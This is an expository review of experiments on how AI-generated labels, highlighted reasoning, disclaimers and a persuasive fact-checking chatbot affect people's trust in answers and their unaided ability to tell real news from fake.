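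The third group also relied on its labels, though many were wrong. False claims with AI images did better there than in the group with correct labels, because some of those images had no label. Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, likewise found in three experiments with 1,313 people that readers follow warnings on news headlines with little regard to the warnings' quality. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports that fact-checks from a language model can leave people worse at telling true headlines from false ones than if they had no help.

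Höltervennhoff and colleagues also asked whether people had noticed AI-generated images without a label. In the group where a third of the AI images were unlabelled, 72.0% said yes, compared with 67.3% in the group where every AI image was labelled. The question itself may have prompted some people to say yes, but the answers suggest that people can't estimate a labeller's miss rate from its output, and they would need that rate to decide how much to infer from a missing label.

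Two other teams found that labelling some images makes unlabelled ones seem more authentic. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, a preregistered German experiment with Instagram-style posts, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) found that people rated unlabelled images as slightly more authentic after seeing labelled ones. This effect was about a fifth as large as the labels' direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result from two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts.

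Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found no spillover when they put AI labels on news headlines, and suggest that text and images may work differently. Altay and Gilardi may also have missed a real spillover by chance, as some studies will, because an effect a fifth the size of another takes about 25 times as many people to detect. Other studies were not designed in a way that could detect a spillover. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative British sample, but half of the participants saw a labelled text and half an unlabelled one, which measures only the direct effect.

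The evidence therefore suggests that the effect is real but usually small, and that it grows when warnings are conspicuous and readers believe someone has checked most of the material. A chatbot that advertises its built-in error checker would create both conditions.

### When a highlight marks support instead of doubt

The "TRUE" stamps suggest a design for AI output that marks the passages a checker has approved as well as those it doubts, and leaves unchecked passages plain. But a wrong answer marked as approved would be more convincing.

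Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *HoT*. HoT, short for Highlighted Chain of Thought, prompts a language model to repeat the user's question with the key facts marked, then to mark where its reasoning uses those facts. The user sees matching colours in the question and the answer. The highlights make the answer look well grounded, although they don't judge whether it is right.

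The researchers asked 63 students to decide whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Each student judged ten answers, with up to two minutes for each, and saw either highlighted answers or the same answers without highlights. Half the answers in the pool were wrong.

| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
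| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

Students were faster and more trusting with highlights. If these averages are treated as one reader's scores, sensitivity (d′) is 1.39 without highlights and 1.14 with them, while the tendency to accept answers (c) rises from 0.11 to 0.45. Most of the change is therefore a greater readiness to accept answers, with perhaps some loss of sensitivity. The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 17-point fall in accuracy on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error, while the 6-point rise on correct answers is less than one standard error.

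Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help in practice, because models are right far more than half the time. By their figures, highlights raise overall accuracy if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If a model gives 1,000 answers and 950 are correct, users without highlights would reject 201 correct answers and accept 14 wrong ones. With highlights, they would reject 147 and accept 23. They would make fewer mistakes in total but accept more of the model's errors. Highlights therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than about six times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, as it easily could be for a drug dose or a court filing.

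### Disclaimers, uncertainty highlights and withheld answers

Warnings have the opposite weakness, since they can put people off good answers as well as bad ones. Bo and colleagues compared the disclaimer and the uncertainty highlights described earlier with a third approach, in which the model's response gave an argument for an answer but left users to work out the answer themselves. On a bean-counting question, for example, the response included every step except the final calculation.

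On the law school logic problems, the results were:

| Form of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertainty highlights | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

People given plain advice followed bad advice almost as often as good, which shows how hard the task was. Highlighting and withholding the answer each made people follow less of both good and bad advice. Only the disclaimer produced a gap between following good and bad advice that differed reliably from the gap with plain advice (p = .04). This is modest evidence because it is one of several comparisons.

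Withholding the answer made people think longer, but extra thought did not reliably lead to better choices. In the bean task, people given the full advice moved at least slightly towards it in 91% of cases where it would have helped them. When they had to do the last calculation themselves, this fell to 67%. Some probably decided it was not worth the trouble.

People also misjudged their own decisions. On the logic problems, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than when they had chosen well. Among the individual groups, only those who saw uncertainty highlights showed this pattern reliably. People who feel surer after a mistake have no reason to change their approach, so repeated use without feedback may teach them very little.

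Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to everyday use. Each person saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer that never changes. Everyone also had to answer alone before seeing any advice, which makes people think harder, so users who turn to a chatbot first may rely on it more than even the plain-advice group did.

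### A month of help from a persuasive chatbot

To find out whether such help builds or erodes skill, researchers have to take the help away. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, did this with the same 67 people in three sessions, each two weeks apart.

In each session, people first judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the correct answer. After the discussion, they judged the same items again, and then judged four new items alone.

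While the chatbot was available, it raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points from the first judgment to the second. People changed 81% of their initially wrong answers and almost none of their right ones.

The judgments made alone were less encouraging:

| Unaided accuracy | Change from week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Before the chatbot, in each session | −6.8 points (95% interval −15.3 to 1.7) |
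| On new items, just after the chatbot | −15.3 points (p < .001) |

The second fall came almost entirely from fake items, on which accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items barely changed. If people had only become more trusting, they would have done better on real items, so they seem to have become worse at telling real from fake as well as less suspicious.

The study cannot show that the chatbot caused the loss, because it had no group that did the same tasks without AI. People may have grown bored with judging news by the third session. The 49 news items were also spread over the three sessions, so the fakes in week 4 may have been harder to spot.

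Wrong advice is unlikely to explain this result, because the researchers had tried the system on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it misjudged. That makes the result more worrying in one respect, since people were no better at judging alone even after using a chatbot that had judged all the remaining items correctly.

Rani and colleagues suspect the decline was partly temporary, since accuracy fell more just after people used the chatbot than at the start of the next session. People might stop scrutinising news once they are used to help, then recover over the following two weeks. But the immediate fall was only 8.5 points larger, with a rough 95% interval of −4 to 21. The data are compatible with temporary dependence, with a lasting decline of about 10 points in both measures, and with a decline unrelated to AI.

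The test may also have missed something people learned. One participant said in week 4 that the chatbot had taught them to cross-check a story against several credible sources. Cross-checking is a good procedure, but it doesn't help someone judge a headline and a picture without looking anything up. A test that allowed searching could have given a different result.

Participants' impressions of how much they had learned were unreliable. Eighteen of the 67 doubted the chatbot at first but came to believe it had taught them something, while the group's overall accuracy was falling. Others noticed the problem, including one who said of the fact-checking, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process".

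### Why the bias labels did no measurable harm

In the first bias-label study, readers who had seen AI labels scored a little higher afterwards than those who had seen none. The two studies differ in many ways.

| | AI bias labels | Rani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 470, in three groups | 67, in one group |
| Form of help | A highlight | A conversation of up to nine rounds |
| Reader's own judgment | With the highlight showing | Before the conversation |
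| Wrong advice | Probably on about a quarter of the sentences | Misjudged items removed in advance |
| Duration | 12 minutes | Four weeks |
| Comparison | Readers without labels | The same people in week 0 |
| Unaided result | d = 0.21 (p = .077) | −15.3 points |

The order of judgment and advice can't explain the difference. Making people commit to an answer first should encourage them to think, as Bo and colleagues note, but the chatbot users did this and the label readers did not. If order were decisive, the results should have been reversed.

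Timing is a more likely explanation for the different results, which describe different stages of use and so do not conflict. Label readers took their test within minutes, after a single set of 23 sentences. The matching point in the chatbot study is the end of the first session, which the researchers used as the baseline for the 15.3-point fall, so that figure does not show whether the first session helped or harmed. The chatbot could have helped at first and done damage only with repeated use, and bias labels might do the same if people read with them for a month.

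The form of the help may also matter. A highlighted sentence leaves the reader some work, whereas a persuasive chatbot supplies the verdict, evidence and reasoning, so the user can get everything right by agreeing. Over the month, users expressed agreement about a third more often, while the chatbot asked fewer questions.

Rani and colleagues also looked at which conversational habits were associated with better judgment on fake items. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better afterwards (r = 0.29, p = .047). When conversations gave away the answer at the start, accuracy at the beginning of sessions tended to be lower (r = −0.31). This agrees with inoculation research, which finds that people retain a lesson better if they practise applying it. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers calculated dozens of such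 correlations and a few would pass the .05 threshold by chance. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a chatbot has less to correct when someone already judges well.

A direct test would give one group persuasive answers, a second guiding questions, a third simple highlights and a fourth no AI. It would follow all four groups for a month, showing each person the same news items in a different order. Until someone runs such a test, the most defensible reading is that brief exposure to AI labels is harmless or mildly useful for unaided judgment, and that the effect of long exposure is unknown.

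### Other evidence on skill after AI help ends

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In experiments by Vicente and Matute, participants who diagnosed an invented disease with an AI's help kept making many of its errors after it was switched off, but those errors were consistent. Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had used AI to help them detect cancer became worse at detecting it alone. Unlike most people in these experiments, the doctors already had a skill they could lose, whereas a novice who relies on flags mainly misses a chance to learn.

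Research on handing mental work to other tools, which Rani and colleagues also cite, has found that people regain lost skills in some cases and have lasting deficits in others, depending on the skill and the kind of help. Nobody has followed users of AI flags long enough to say whether they would regain any skills they lost.

Help can also leave people better at judging on their own, as the human bias labels did. In the chatbot study, however, users scored best while they had the chatbot's help, and the later sessions gave no evidence that they could score as well without it.
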